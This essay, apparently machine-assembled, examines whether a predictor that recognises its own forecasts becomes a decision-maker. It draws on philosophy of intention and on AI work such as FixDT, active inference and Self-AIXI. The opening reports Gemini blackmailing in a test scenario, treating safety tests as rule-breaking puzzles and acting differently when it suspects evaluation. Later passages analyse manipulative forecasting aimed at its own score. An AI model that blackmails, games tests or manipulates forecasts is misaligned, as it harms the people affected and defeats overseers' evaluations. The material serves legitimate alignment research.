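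Google DeepMind suggests instead that Gemini may be unusually inclined to treat contrived settings as puzzles in which breaking the usual rules is part of the game, as it is in hacking contests. In some runs, Gemini seemed to become absorbed in the puzzle even when it suspected a safety test. The researchers thought it unlikely that Gemini had planted misleading reasoning to excuse its behaviour, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that its view of the setting caused its actions.

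Both explanations fit Gemini's lower rate of misbehaviour when it suspected a trap. A forecaster might expect an AI that spots a trap in a story to refuse, and an agent that wants to pass the test would also refuse. The three settings are unrepresentative, because the researchers chose them for Gemini's striking results. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, which covers a different set of simulated scenarios, reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of them, and up to 8% when an auditor tried to provoke it. Recognising the test usually made Gemini behave more safely in those scenarios, but sometimes less safely.

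The blackmail scenario resembles a self-predicting question in one respect. Gemini's continuation determines what Alex does, so no fact about Alex can show that the continuation was wrong. But the possible endings aren't equally likely, because the drama of the story favours blackmail and Gemini's safety training should favour refusal. A cleaner experiment would give the story two harmless, equally plausible endings and vary what each ending caused outside the story.

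## Human decisions as predictions about oneself

People can also make some answers about themselves true by giving them. Suppose Nina is at an ice-cream counter that sells chocolate and raspberry, and the seller asks what she will have. If she says "I'll have the chocolate", she will have chocolate, and the same goes for raspberry. Her sentence has the form of a forecast, but we would normally call it a decision. Philosophers of action disagree about whether it could be both.

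### Velleman's theory of intention

In the 1980s the philosopher David Velleman proposed that an intention is a kind of belief. When Nina decides on raspberry, she forms the belief that she will order it, and this belief helps cause her to do so. Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention, though. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and realises that this belief is keeping him awake, but who doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore adds that the person must form the belief out of a desire for it to come true and must understand that it is self-fulfilling.

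Before Nina decides what to order, she knows that the belief "I'll order chocolate" would come true if she formed it, and that "I'll order raspberry" would too. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, which he defines as the freedom to "affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong" (quoted in Fernandes 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*).

Velleman thinks Nina keeps this freedom even if she has ordered chocolate on a hundred hot afternoons and all the evidence suggests she will do so again. That evidence still includes the fact that if she expected to order raspberry, she would order it. Velleman compares her to a doctor who announces where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor may already know where the patient will go, but if he named a different ward, the nurse would take the patient there instead and he would still be right.

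This is meant to explain why we feel free when we decide. Velleman distinguishes two kinds of openness, which Holton's handout *Free Will XV* sets out. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't fix what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't fix how we must describe it to describe it correctly. Velleman thinks people mistake epistemic openness for causal openness. Nina could therefore feel free even if the laws of nature had already settled her order.

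### The desire to know what one is doing

Expecting to order a particular ice cream doesn't by itself make anyone order it. Velleman argues that people also have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he specifies that an agent wants this knowledge while he is acting, and mainly gets it by knowing shortly beforehand what he is about to do. If Nina expected to order raspberry and then asked for chocolate, she would not have known what she was about to do. Expecting raspberry therefore gives her an extra motive to order it.

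Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nina's desire for chocolate has a strength of 5, her desire for raspberry has a strength of 4, and her desire to act as she expects adds 2 to whichever flavour she expects. Raspberry wins by 6 to 5 if she expects raspberry, and chocolate wins by 7 to 4 if she expects chocolate, so either belief would come true. But if her desire for chocolate had a strength of 8, expecting raspberry would raise her desire for raspberry only to 6, so she would order chocolate and her belief would be false. She therefore has epistemic freedom only when her other motives are closely balanced.

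Velleman accepts that strong motives limit what a person can decide in this way, and Fernandes calls this a serious concern. People seem to decide against strong desires, as when someone who craves chocolate orders raspberry because her doctor told her to avoid chocolate. Velleman wants to allow for such decisions. The desire for self-knowledge would then have to be strong enough to help overcome a craving, which is a strong claim about a desire that most people have never noticed.

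A defender could reply that the desire for self-knowledge is rarely the only motive. Nina's concern for her health also gives her a reason to choose raspberry, so the desire for self-knowledge may only need to settle a close choice. But it must still motivate her to fulfil beliefs that she doesn't otherwise care about. People often live up to a flattering belief about themselves, such as that they are generous, because they like the idea of being that way. It is less obvious that they would make an effort to fulfil a belief about raspberry ice cream.

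### Joyce on believing that one has decided

James Joyce and Jenann Ismael have a version of the theory that doesn't need this desire. According to Fernandes, they take the belief to be about the decision instead of the action. Nina decides on raspberry by coming to believe, as she deliberates, that this is her decision. They compare this to promising, where saying "I promise" makes the promise. The belief must be true because it is the decision it describes. Joyce also requires Nina to believe that her decision will cause her to order raspberry, since something must still connect the decision to the order.

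*Levi on causal decision theory* (Joyce 2002) argues that nobody can decide deliberately without forming beliefs about their own decisions. It holds that these beliefs help explain how an action comes about but play no part in justifying it. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) argues that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions". Nina's belief is so closely tied to the cause of her order that it creates new evidence, which can outweigh the hundred afternoons of chocolate.

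Joyce argues that this freedom doesn't permit bad reasoning such as "I'll probably order chocolate, so I should order chocolate," because decision theory never uses this inference. To work out an option's value, we multiply the value of each possible result by its probability given that option, then add the products. Suppose Nina rates fresh chocolate ice cream at 8, stale chocolate at 4 and raspberry at 6, and there is a three-in-four chance that the chocolate is fresh. Chocolate is then worth 7 and raspberry 6. The calculation doesn't use the probability that Nina will order chocolate, so the answer is the same whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to order it.

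Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, points out an exception. Some people enjoy defying predictions about themselves, and for them a prediction can be a good reason to act. Suppose Nina gets 2 extra points of enjoyment from ordering the flavour she didn't expect to order. If she expects chocolate, raspberry is worth 8 and chocolate 7, so she should order raspberry. If she expects raspberry, chocolate is worth 9 and raspberry 6, so she should order chocolate. So she either mispredicts her order or fails to act on her preferences.

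### Levi's case against predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that while Nina is deliberating, she shouldn't assign any probability to ordering chocolate or raspberry. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he bases this on what she would be willing to bet.

Suppose Nina prefers chocolate to raspberry, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders chocolate. She can take the bet and then order chocolate, so she gains at any price below $10, and her fair price is $10. If the price she would pay measures how likely she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain that she will order chocolate. But then raspberry is no longer a real possibility for her, which leaves her with only one option. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes rule out some of the available options, so he gives up the probabilities that people assign to their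 own choices.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, challenged an earlier version of this argument. As Levi reports the objection, Nina might doubt that she will actually order chocolate, and would then be unwise to pay almost $10 for a bet that could earn her only a few cents. Levi answers that taking the bet and ordering chocolate are a single option, and that Nina is sure she will carry out whichever option she chooses.

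A bet on raspberry shows how odd these betting rates are. Suppose Nina's preference for chocolate is worth $2 to her. She would pay up to $8 for a bet that pays $10 if she orders raspberry, because she could then order raspberry and her $2 profit would make up for the flavour. If someone offered her only one of the two bets, she would pay up to $10 for the one on chocolate or $8 for the one on raspberry. These prices imply probabilities of 100% and 80% for two outcomes that can't both happen. If the prize were $100, the implied probability of raspberry would rise to 98%, although her tastes would be the same.

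Fernandes concludes from this kind of difficulty that betting is the wrong way to measure these probabilities, because a bet can change the decision. Nina could instead use how committed she feels to ordering chocolate to estimate how likely she is to order it. Levi agrees that Nina's betting rates don't reveal what she believes in this situation. He also allows that she could have such probabilities without contradicting herself, but he thinks they would be useless to her, since the purpose of a probability is to help work out what options are worth.

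### Hájek's reply

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek thinks it would be strange if Nina were the only person who couldn't estimate what she will order. A friend who knows her habits might put the chance of chocolate at 70%. Nina knows her habits too, and can also notice herself leaning towards one flavour. If she had a probability in mind before reaching the counter, then under Levi's rule she would lose it when she began to deliberate and regain it when she finished, even though she had learned nothing that would justify losing it.

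The rule would also affect her beliefs about other things. Hájek's example is a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Suppose Nina is similarly certain that her son will sulk if and only if she orders raspberry. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that he will sulk, she must also think there is a 30% chance that she will order raspberry. So if she can't assign a probability to her order, she can't assign one to her son's mood either.

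Hájek also denies that someone who assigns probabilities to her own choices has nothing to choose between. Nina might be certain that she will pick the better flavour and still need time to work out which one that is. Until she does, both remain possible as far as she knows. Even if she were certain that she would order chocolate, she would still be able to order raspberry. A rational person also needn't be certain that she will always choose rationally.

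In his remaining example, Nina likes both flavours equally and decides to toss a fair coin, so she ought to give each a probability of one half. This is less convincing against Levi, who could reply that she is no longer deliberating about the flavour once she leaves the choice to the coin. The replies about habits and about her son are harder for Levi to answer, unless he insists that probabilities which don't guide a choice are not worth having.

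Liu and Price argue that the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is essentially about words, because the two philosophers use "belief", "prediction" and "intention" differently. That may explain why Joyce calls Nina's settled intention a belief while Levi denies that she can predict her choice. But Levi and Hájek also differ in practice, since only Hájek would let Nina use her estimate of what she will order to judge whether her son will sulk.

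### Whether the belief comes before its evidence

Once Nina believes that she will order raspberry, she has good evidence that she will, because she knows that she has the belief and that beliefs of this kind come true. The philosopher Rae Langton objected in 2004 that Nina gets this evidence only after she forms the belief. Before that, she had no more evidence for raspberry than for chocolate, so she had to form the belief without adequate grounds, which Langton compared to faith.

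In an example Fernandes adapts from Langton, a boy called Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he expects from Santa, within reason. If he comes to believe that he will get a toy bear, his mother finds out and buys one. He would be right whether he expected a bear or something else, but he isn't yet justified in believing he will get either. Learning that his mother buys the presents wouldn't help, because he still wouldn't know which one she was going to buy.

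This objection applies to Velleman, Joyce and Ismael, who all think Nina may form a belief unconstrained by her evidence. Fernandes contrasts their theories with those of Levi and Tomis Kapitan, who connect freedom to ignorance. On an ignorance account, Nina feels free partly because her evidence leaves open what she will order. Fernandes finds this approach more promising but doesn't fully defend it.

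Velleman thinks that Nina can still deliberate if a reliable friend tells her she will order raspberry and she believes him, while Levi thinks that she can't. Fernandes uses a similar case against Velleman. Nina believes she will order raspberry because she trusts her friend, and her desire to act as she expects may now be enough to make her choose it. She knows that this belief is self-fulfilling, and that a belief that she would order chocolate would have been too. She therefore has epistemic freedom over a belief that she accepted from someone else. If so, epistemic freedom can't explain why we feel free about our decisions in particular.

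Fernandes thinks these theories rely on an unstated assumption that people can believe whatever they like. She imagines a man who would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to, but who is too frightened to form the belief. He knows the belief would come true if he formed it, yet swimming doesn't seem to him like something he could decide to do. But if we assume that Nina can believe things at will, we have already assumed that she can decide, and her guarantee of being right explains nothing further.

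### Gaining a true belief and believing what is true

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, traces the disagreement to two aims that usually go together. One is to acquire a true belief, and the other is to believe what is true. If Nina wants a true belief about whether it is raining, she has to find out whether it is raining, so the difference doesn't matter. At the counter it does. She can prove that she will acquire a true belief whichever flavour she settles on, but the proof doesn't tell her which flavour she will order. (The same two aims lie behind the opposing answers to Greaves's Leap.)

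Antill argues that if the purpose of belief is to determine what is true, Nina isn't permitted to adopt either belief just because it would turn out true, or for a practical reason such as raspberry being more refreshing. That is a reason to order raspberry, but it doesn't show that she will. He thinks that believing for such a reason is also impossible.

A reason for an action, by contrast, only has to show that the action is worth doing, so Nina may take either ice cream if both are good. A reason for a belief has to show that the belief is true, and it can't do this for two beliefs that contradict each other. Philosophers illustrate the problem of choosing between equal options with Buridan's ass, a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey can simply start eating one of them. Antill thinks we can't simply start believing one of two equally supported claims, although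 he allows that some automatic process, perhaps influenced by our wishes, might leave us believing one.

Velleman can reply that people obviously form intentions for practical reasons, so if intentions are beliefs, people must form some beliefs for practical reasons, and Antill is wrong that they can't. This will persuade only someone who already accepts that intentions are beliefs. His critics can agree that people form intentions for practical reasons, but conclude that intentions aren't beliefs because nobody can believe something for practical reasons. Shepherd, in *Intending, believing, and supposing at will*, gives them some support, since he thinks that we sometimes intend at will but finds no good reason to think that we believe at will.

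### "Whether I will" and "whether to"

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates two questions that Nina could ask. One is whether she will order raspberry. She could ask the same about any customer, and she answers it with evidence, such as what she has ordered before. The other is whether to order raspberry, which she can ask only for herself. She answers it with what she thinks are good reasons to order it, such as its sharper taste. Either way, she expects to order raspberry, but for different kinds of reasons.

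Answering the first question doesn't answer the second. Hieronymi imagines volunteering for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts, then tell you that they will send you for a walk. You believe them, but you are still sitting down. To walk intentionally, you will still have to decide to, for a reason that seems to you to favour walking. If the scientists told Nina that they would make her choose raspberry, she could be certain that she would choose it and still not have chosen.

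Unlike Levi, Hieronymi thinks that Nina can be certain of her choice while she is making it. Suppose a friend who knows her well says that she will choose raspberry once she has tasted it. She trusts him completely, but she hasn't tasted it yet and doesn't see the appeal. Then she tries a spoonful, likes it and orders it. She didn't need to forget or doubt the prediction to decide. If anything, tasting it would have made her more confident that he was right.

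Hieronymi argues that a decision is pointless when nothing we decide will affect the outcome. A person might have a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease whatever they do. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no decision to make about it. Nina, by contrast, is certain what she will order, but her order still depends on her decision. Levi conflates being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it when he treats an option that Nina is certain she will not take as one she no longer has.

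The answers to the two questions can conflict. Suppose Nina thinks she should skip ice cream today, but predicts that she will give in when she passes the shop. She could walk home along another street. Hieronymi regards this as a sensible response to ordinary weakness of will. Nina uses a prediction about her own decision to make a better one, so the two kinds of reasoning can't be as separate as some philosophers have claimed.

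### Prediction, decision or both

Suppose Nina is choosing between two flavours. She knows that she would be right whichever one she expected to order, has no evidence about which she will order, and settles on raspberry because she wants something sharp. Velleman would say that she has predicted and decided in a single step. Joyce would agree, but thinks Nina's prediction is primarily about her decision. Levi would say that she has made a decision, and can predict her order only once she has finished deliberating. Hieronymi would also call it a decision, because Nina answered the question of whether to order raspberry. The decision leaves Nina expecting to order raspberry, but Hieronymi thinks she needs no evidence for this, since people are entitled to rely on their ability to do what they decide unless something shows that they can't.

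They could all agree that Nina now expects raspberry, that she will get it, and that she would have been just as right if she had expected chocolate. They disagree about what makes a belief about the future a prediction. If she only needs good evidence for the belief once she holds it, settling on raspberry can be both a prediction and a decision. If she must form the belief because of evidence that it is true, settling on raspberry is only a decision, because she had no more evidence for raspberry than for chocolate and chose raspberry for its taste.

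## Whether a predictor that recognises itself becomes a decision-maker

Nina settled on raspberry because she wanted something sharp, so her belief that she would order it is arguably a decision. A predictor may likewise work out that it is predicting its own answer to the A-or-B question and that either answer would be correct, and then answer A. To count as a decision-maker, it must treat more than one output as open to it and choose among them by their consequences. Recognising itself could lead it to treat both answers as open, because it now sees that it could correctly give either. There are five arguments that it would then also choose by consequences, or do something close to it.

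### The argument from forced choice

The simplest argument uses only the structure of the question:

1. The predictor has to answer A or B.
2. It knows that the answer is its own and that either would be right, so accuracy doesn't settle which to give.
3. The predictor therefore selects the answer itself.
4. To select between alternatives is to decide.

The first three steps hold for any predictor that can't abstain, but the fourth doesn't, because many machines select without deciding. When people call a lift from two floors at once, its wiring determines where it goes first. The logical inductor's algorithm takes the first workable set of prices on its list, and the program that searches for a proof that it returns A never evaluates returning B.

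A defender could answer that the predictor, unlike the lift, has some idea that it is selecting something, but its reasoning about itself may not affect what it prints. Suppose the predictor works out that both answers would be right, and its code then has the instruction "if tied, print the first option". A version without that reasoning would have printed the same letter.

People also make arbitrary selections, and we still credit them with decisions. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to pick that one, but her pick is part of a larger choice to buy soup, which did depend on outcomes. A predictor that answers only because a program has called it has made no such larger choice.

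### Actions and goals as beliefs

A second argument redefines actions and goals as kinds of belief. In *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if some *actuator* (a motor, a muscle or a computer program) makes it happen whenever the predictor believes it. A goal is a belief that the predictor thinks is probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions, and neither is "I will freeze", because the predictor thinks it unlikely.

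On these definitions, a predictor that recognises itself has actions once it sees that its answers come true because it gives them, and it has goals once it foresees what its answers will lead to. If having actions and goals is enough to make a system a decision-maker, a predictor that meets both conditions is one.

The essay raises a problem with its definition of action. Like the belief that it will drink, the predictor's belief "I will be hydrated" may come true whenever the predictor holds it, but being hydrated is a result of drinking rather than something the predictor does. The essay therefore restricts actions to the smallest set of beliefs that contains everything the predictor knows about its actuator. This set includes the belief about drinking but not the one about hydration.

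The definition of a goal has a similar difficulty, which that restriction doesn't remove. The predictor expects that drinking the water will leave fingerprints on the glass, and the fingerprints depend on its action, so they count as a goal just as hydration does. The problem is worse for a predictor with a fixed bias towards the letter A. If answering A makes the office order paper, the predictor expects paper, so paper is a goal. If researchers swap the consequences, its goal reverses to an office without new paper, although it still answers A.

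The essay admits that its definition leaves out long-term goals. A child who will one day win an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to, so by that definition the medal isn't one of her goals. To fix this, the essay proposes adding a *drive*, a bias in favour of "I will win an Olympic medal" that is strong enough to make her beliefs about what she will eat and how she will train adapt to it, rather than the other way round.

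This would also solve the problem of the fingerprints, because no drive maintains that belief. But a drive favours some outcomes over others, and the definition of a predictor doesn't imply that it has one. The argument from definition therefore works only if it assumes that the predictor has a drive, which is the point in dispute.

### A decision theory built from forecasts

A third argument is based on a working construction, the decision theory Abram Demski describes in *FixDT*, in which an agent chooses only its own probabilities. The researcher Scott Garrabrant came up with the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski's opening example is the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall in front of it.

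The agent starts with a reaction function, which describes how the world would respond to each forecast. It keeps only the fixed points, the forecasts that match how the world would respond to them, and picks the one with the highest expected *utility*, a measure of how good an outcome is. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot strongly expects it to, the robot can run the motor by settling on the forecast that it will run, without needing a separate list of actions.

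Suppose a charity uses a predictor to forecast whether an appeal will reach its target, and the volunteers read the forecast. If the forecast is below 0.5, most of them stay at home and the chance of success is 0.2. If it is between 0.5 and 0.9, they campaign and the chance is 0.7. If it is above 0.9, a local newspaper also takes an interest, which raises the chance to 0.75. The only fixed points are 0.2 and 0.7. If success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, their expected utilities are 20 and 70, so FixDT announces 0.7.

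| How the predictor selects | Forecast | Resulting chance of success | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| FixDT, success worth 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| FixDT, failure worth 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Highest chance of success, honest or not | 0.95 | 0.75 | No |

FixDT differs from plain manipulation, which would announce 0.95 to bring in the newspaper. It also differs from score-maximising, which would choose the forecast of 0.2, where failure is likely, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for 0.7. The argument is that a FixDT agent clearly makes decisions, and so does any predictor with several self-consistent forecasts.

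The two positions look alike, but Demski doubts that a FixDT agent could learn which one it is in. It observes only what happens after the forecast it gives, so it can't check what other forecasts would have led to. Suppose the charity's predictor gives 40% of the weight to the true reaction function and 60% to a mistaken one, under which the chance of success always lies halfway between the forecast and 0.2. The weighted average implies that announcing 0.7 would produce a chance of 0.55, so 0.7 appears not to be self-consistent. The only forecast that still looks self-consistent is 0.2, so the predictor announces it, and appeals succeed one time in five. Both functions predicted that result, so the predictor will never discover its mistake, however many appeals it sees.

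A predictor can have two self-consistent answers even when its own model of the situation contains only one, and therefore no choice to make.

### Choosing an output for its effects

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wanted to build a question-answering system that isn't an agent, so he needed a test for when a system has become one. He calls a system goal-seeking if it applies its model of the world to its own output and chooses that output partly for the effects it predicts the output will have. Even a goal as modest as "answer my question" would worry him, because a capable system might find that rewiring the operator's brain counts as answering.

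The fourth argument combines this test with the fact that, when forecasts affect outcomes, a predictor must account for its own forecast's effects to be accurate. A predictor that recognises itself can do this, and training for accuracy may encourage it to. Its forecasts then depend on their predicted effects, which seems to be what Byrnes means by goal-seeking.

However, a forecast can depend on its effects even if the predictor didn't choose it for those effects. Byrnes allows for a system that happens to model the effects of its output but doesn't use that information. The matching predictor does use it, but only to check whether a forecast would still be true once issued, and never to judge whether one outcome is better than another. Byrnes hoped for a system that doesn't reason about the consequences of its output at all, so he might not accept this as safe. On the A-or-B question, though,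 both answers pass the check, and the matching predictor makes no further use of its information about their effects.

The score-maximiser is a clearer case because it compares forecasts by the scores they would bring about. It therefore chooses a forecast for its effect, and Byrnes's test rightly classifies it as goal-seeking.

A system can also appear to choose outputs for their effects because of how it searches. Numbers make Byrnes's example of this easier to follow. Suppose a predictor assigns answer A a probability of 0.6 and expects it to lead to one of 500 slightly different futures, all equally likely. It assigns answer B a probability of 0.4 and expects it to lead to only one future. Each future that begins with A has a probability of 0.0012, so a predictor that searches for the single most likely future will find the one that begins with B. If A and B exchanged their consequences,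 it would find the one that begins with A, which would have a probability of 0.6. An observer might conclude that the predictor wanted a predictable world. Byrnes also expected predictors to lean towards outputs that make their next inputs more typical, but he was unsure what a manipulative predictor would be aiming at and wrote that he kept changing his mind.

### Acting as making predictions true

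The fifth argument comes from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, a brain constantly tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. It can revise the prediction, which is perception, or change the world to match it, which is action. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the theory to language models in roughly this way:

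1. A system that reduces prediction error can do so by changing its predictions or by changing the world.
2. A language model's outputs change the world, including the text that it or its successors will later read.
3. A model that perceives these effects will therefore learn to make the world match its predictions.

The second step is hard to dispute. People publish text that models write, carry out plans that models suggest and feed model output into other software. Kulveit and colleagues thought the main thing missing in 2023 was a quick way for these effects to reach the model, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. They expected developers to shorten this loop for commercial reasons, for example by training on users' conversations or updating a model continuously. They predicted that models would then acquire a drive to change the world, even if nobody tried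 to make them more like agents.

They also expected the loop to help a model recognise itself. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that encounters more and more conversations it wrote and begins to recognise itself as the speaker. Kulveit and colleagues compare the model to a person who sees the world only through footage from dozens of security cameras. Knowing her own hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but waving a hand and looking for the movement would work better.

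A reader's review of *FixDT* sketches how a predictor could do the same. Two devices each have two positions. One responds to the predictor's forecasts and the other is a fair coin, but the predictor doesn't know which is which. Suppose the responsive device matches the forecast nine times in ten, and after ten rounds the first device has matched nine times and the second five. The odds that the first is the responsive one are then more than 6,000 to one. The predictor has learned which part of the world follows its forecasts, and it could have learned this from forecasts drawn at random. The reviewer adds that this works only for devices that push confident forecasts further towards certainty, because a device that pulls them back towards one half never gives the predictor anything to choose.

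The third step of the argument depends on how developers train the model. If they save its conversations as text and train on them later, this is the stop-gradient case again. A shorter loop then means the model is trained on its own words sooner, but training still doesn't reward it for making them come true. Even when training does reward this, a model that answers A and a model that answers B both eliminate all the prediction error, so a drive to reduce error can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than the other.

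In active inference, people aim at particular outcomes because their preferences are among their predictions. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), the theory represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. To choose an action, the agent supposes that it has already reached its goal and asks what it most probably did to get there.

In *agents as webs of beliefs*, Ngo (2026) gives the example of a runner who has a 0.36 chance of winning next month's race if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. She expects to train with probability 0.25, so her overall chance of winning is 0.12. If she supposes that she won, the probability that she trained is 0.09 divided by 0.12, or 0.75. If she then trains with that probability, her chance of winning rises to 0.28.

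Ngo objects that a runner who wants to win should simply train. The figure of 0.75 reflects her earlier habits, and a runner who had expected to train with probability 0.05 would reach only 0.32. Repeating the procedure helps, raising 0.75 to 0.96. Ngo's second objection is harder to answer. If the runner fixes her probability of winning at 0.5, no amount of training can make that probability correct, and she can restore consistency only by believing something false about the race.

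Ngo therefore replaces the fixed belief with a weak upward force on that belief. Suppose the force adds 0.001 per unit of probability of winning to the score of her beliefs, and the score falls by the square of the distance between a belief about the race and the evidence. The force then raises her estimate of winning if she trains only from 0.36 to 0.3605. But it raises her expectation of training to 1, because whatever she expected about training would come true, so no evidence counts against it.

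This turns the argument about hidden preferences into a theory of how ordinary agents act. But Ngo has to add the force, because the runner's beliefs were already consistent at 0.25, and without the force she had no reason to change them.

### Why predicting an action isn't enough

The argument against calling such a predictor a decision-maker is that it can predict its own output without choosing for a reason. Nina had a reason for ordering raspberry, and if she had learned that the raspberry was sweet, she might have ordered chocolate. A predictor that prints the first option listed has no such reason, and no information about what A and B lead to would change its answer. In Hieronymi's terms, it has answered the question of what it will say without considering what to say.

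FixDT gives the agent a reason to choose between equally accurate forecasts, but that reason comes from a utility that Demski specifies separately from the agent's beliefs. In the charity example, giving success a value of 100 led to a forecast of 0.7, and giving failure that value led to 0.2, although the predictor's knowledge was the same in both cases. If both outcomes had the same value, FixDT would not break the tie.

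Demski considered moving the preference from the agent to the motor. When the motor runs with exactly the probability that the agent forecasts, every forecast is a fixed point, and experience can't teach the agent to prefer any of them. Demski's alternative was a motor that adds a tenth of the distance between the forecast and 1, so that a forecast of 0.5 makes it run with probability 0.55. The only fixed point is then a forecast of 1, which an agent can learn. Demski disliked this solution because the motor would need information about which outcomes count as success, and a motor with that information might as well make the decision itself.

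*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) shows the same division of labour more precisely in an idealised agent called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Instead of searching, Self-AIXI learns a model of its surroundings and a second model that predicts its own actions. For each action it could take now, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

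Suppose such an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a reward of 4. The right door leads to a room with a green button that gives a reward of 10 and a red button that gives nothing. If the agent's self-model predicts a 30% chance that it will press green, it values the right door at 3 and goes left. But if it ever enters the room, it will press green, because it is then comparing 10 with 0. Its self-model learns from this, and once the predicted chance of pressing green rises above 40%, the agent starts to prefer the right door.

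A second version of the agent has no estimate of reward and does whatever its self-model predicts. In the room, it presses green 30% of the time and observes itself doing so. Its self-model is accurate, and its rate of pressing green stays at 30% on average, just as the 70/30 model stays at 70%. Both versions predict themselves in the same way, but only the one that estimates reward gets better at choosing.

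Self-prediction can also limit what the agent learns. If it always goes left, it never learns that it would press green. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI still needs enough exploration to learn about the world. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, on the assumption that its behaviour is "sensible off-policy", which roughly rules out being badly wrong about actions it seldom takes. They conjectured that this assumption holds except in exotic cases.

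Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider that assumption unjustified and avoid it by having the agent act at random some of the time. If 10% of its choices are random, it goes through the right-hand door at least 5% of the time. It eventually learns that it presses green 95% of the time, and values that door at 9.5. They prove that this version comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance if its random choices are rare enough and its models include the truth about itself and its surroundings.

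Kim and Lee also describe an agent that has no model of its surroundings. It predicts only the total reward that would follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Byrnes mentions a model of the world in the test, but this agent seeks reward without one. Choosing the action with the highest prediction makes it an agent. Without that step, it would still forecast rewards well but would do nothing to obtain them.

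Human decisions may work the same way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Nina also relies on predictions of what she will do later, and she also ranks the flavours.

### Three marks of a decision-maker

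The arguments on both sides suggest three features by which to judge whether a system is a decision-maker. Each comes in degrees, and a system can have one without the others.

The first mark is that the output is *open from the system's own viewpoint*. The system represents more than one answer as something it could give, and sees that each would be correct if given. This much survives of the argument from forced choice and of the self-predictor essay's definition of an action. Velleman's epistemic freedom is the human version. Maxwell's dualist predictor lacks this mark because it treats its own forecast as another machine's. The charity's predictor lacked it too, because it wrongly believed that a forecast of 0.7 would make itself false. This mark is the hardest to observe from outside, since two systems that both answer A may differ only in what they considered before answering.

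The second mark is that the output *varies with its consequences*, which follows from Byrnes's test. Researchers can measure this with the test that swaps the consequences of A and B. The more the output leans towards one consequence, the more strongly the system has this mark.

The third, which comes from FixDT, is that the variation is *coherent across questions*. FixDT's utility function ranks all outcomes on a single scale, so a system that chooses paper over ink and ink over staples should also choose paper over staples.

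Three outcomes make a poor test of coherence, because six of the eight possible answer patterns give a consistent ranking, so a system that answered at random would pass 75% of the time. With six outcomes there are 15 pairs and 32,768 patterns, of which only 720 are consistent, so a random system would pass about 2% of the time. The researchers would also have to vary which outcome in each pair goes with which letter. If the outcome that comes first in the alphabet always went with A, a system that always chose A would produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

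| System | Open from its own viewpoint | Varies with consequences | Coherent across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient model that answers A 70% of the time | Not required | No | Nothing to rank |
| Score-maximiser | Yes | Only if they affect its score | Yes |
| Model with a hidden preference | Usually | Yes | Depends on the preference |
| Person deciding | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The stop-gradient model resembles the lift because its answer comes from its starting point and random sampling, and would be the same whatever A and B led to. With an excellent self-model, it might recognise that both answers were open to it, which is the first mark of a decision-maker. But its answer still wouldn't depend on consequences, so recognising itself wouldn't make it a decision-maker.

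A score-maximiser has all three marks, within narrow limits. On every question where it has influence, it chooses its forecast by the score that will result. On the A-or-B question, it compares what the two answers lead to and finds that they tie. Its final pick is arbitrary, but like the shopper's pick between two tins, it is part of a choice made by comparing outcomes. An operator who asked it only A-or-B questions and swapped the consequences would see no effect and might mistake it for the stop-gradient model.

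A model with a hidden preference has the second mark by definition, and usually has the first as well. The paperclip box is an exception, because it gives the answers that lead to more paperclips without knowing that they are its own. Similarly, the predictor that searches for the single most likely story would consistently give answers that favour predictable futures, even if it never treated those answers as choices. Someone worried about the effects of such systems should care about the second and third marks, whether or not the first is present.

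The third mark matters most when an outcome depends on many answers. If an outcome requires twenty particular answers, and a model favours the right one 92% of the time on each question, it will get all twenty right about 19% of the time. For a second model that leans just as strongly on every question but in unrelated directions, the chance is about one in a million. The second model's answers vary with their consequences as much as the first's do, but it couldn't pursue an outcome that depends on more than a few answers.

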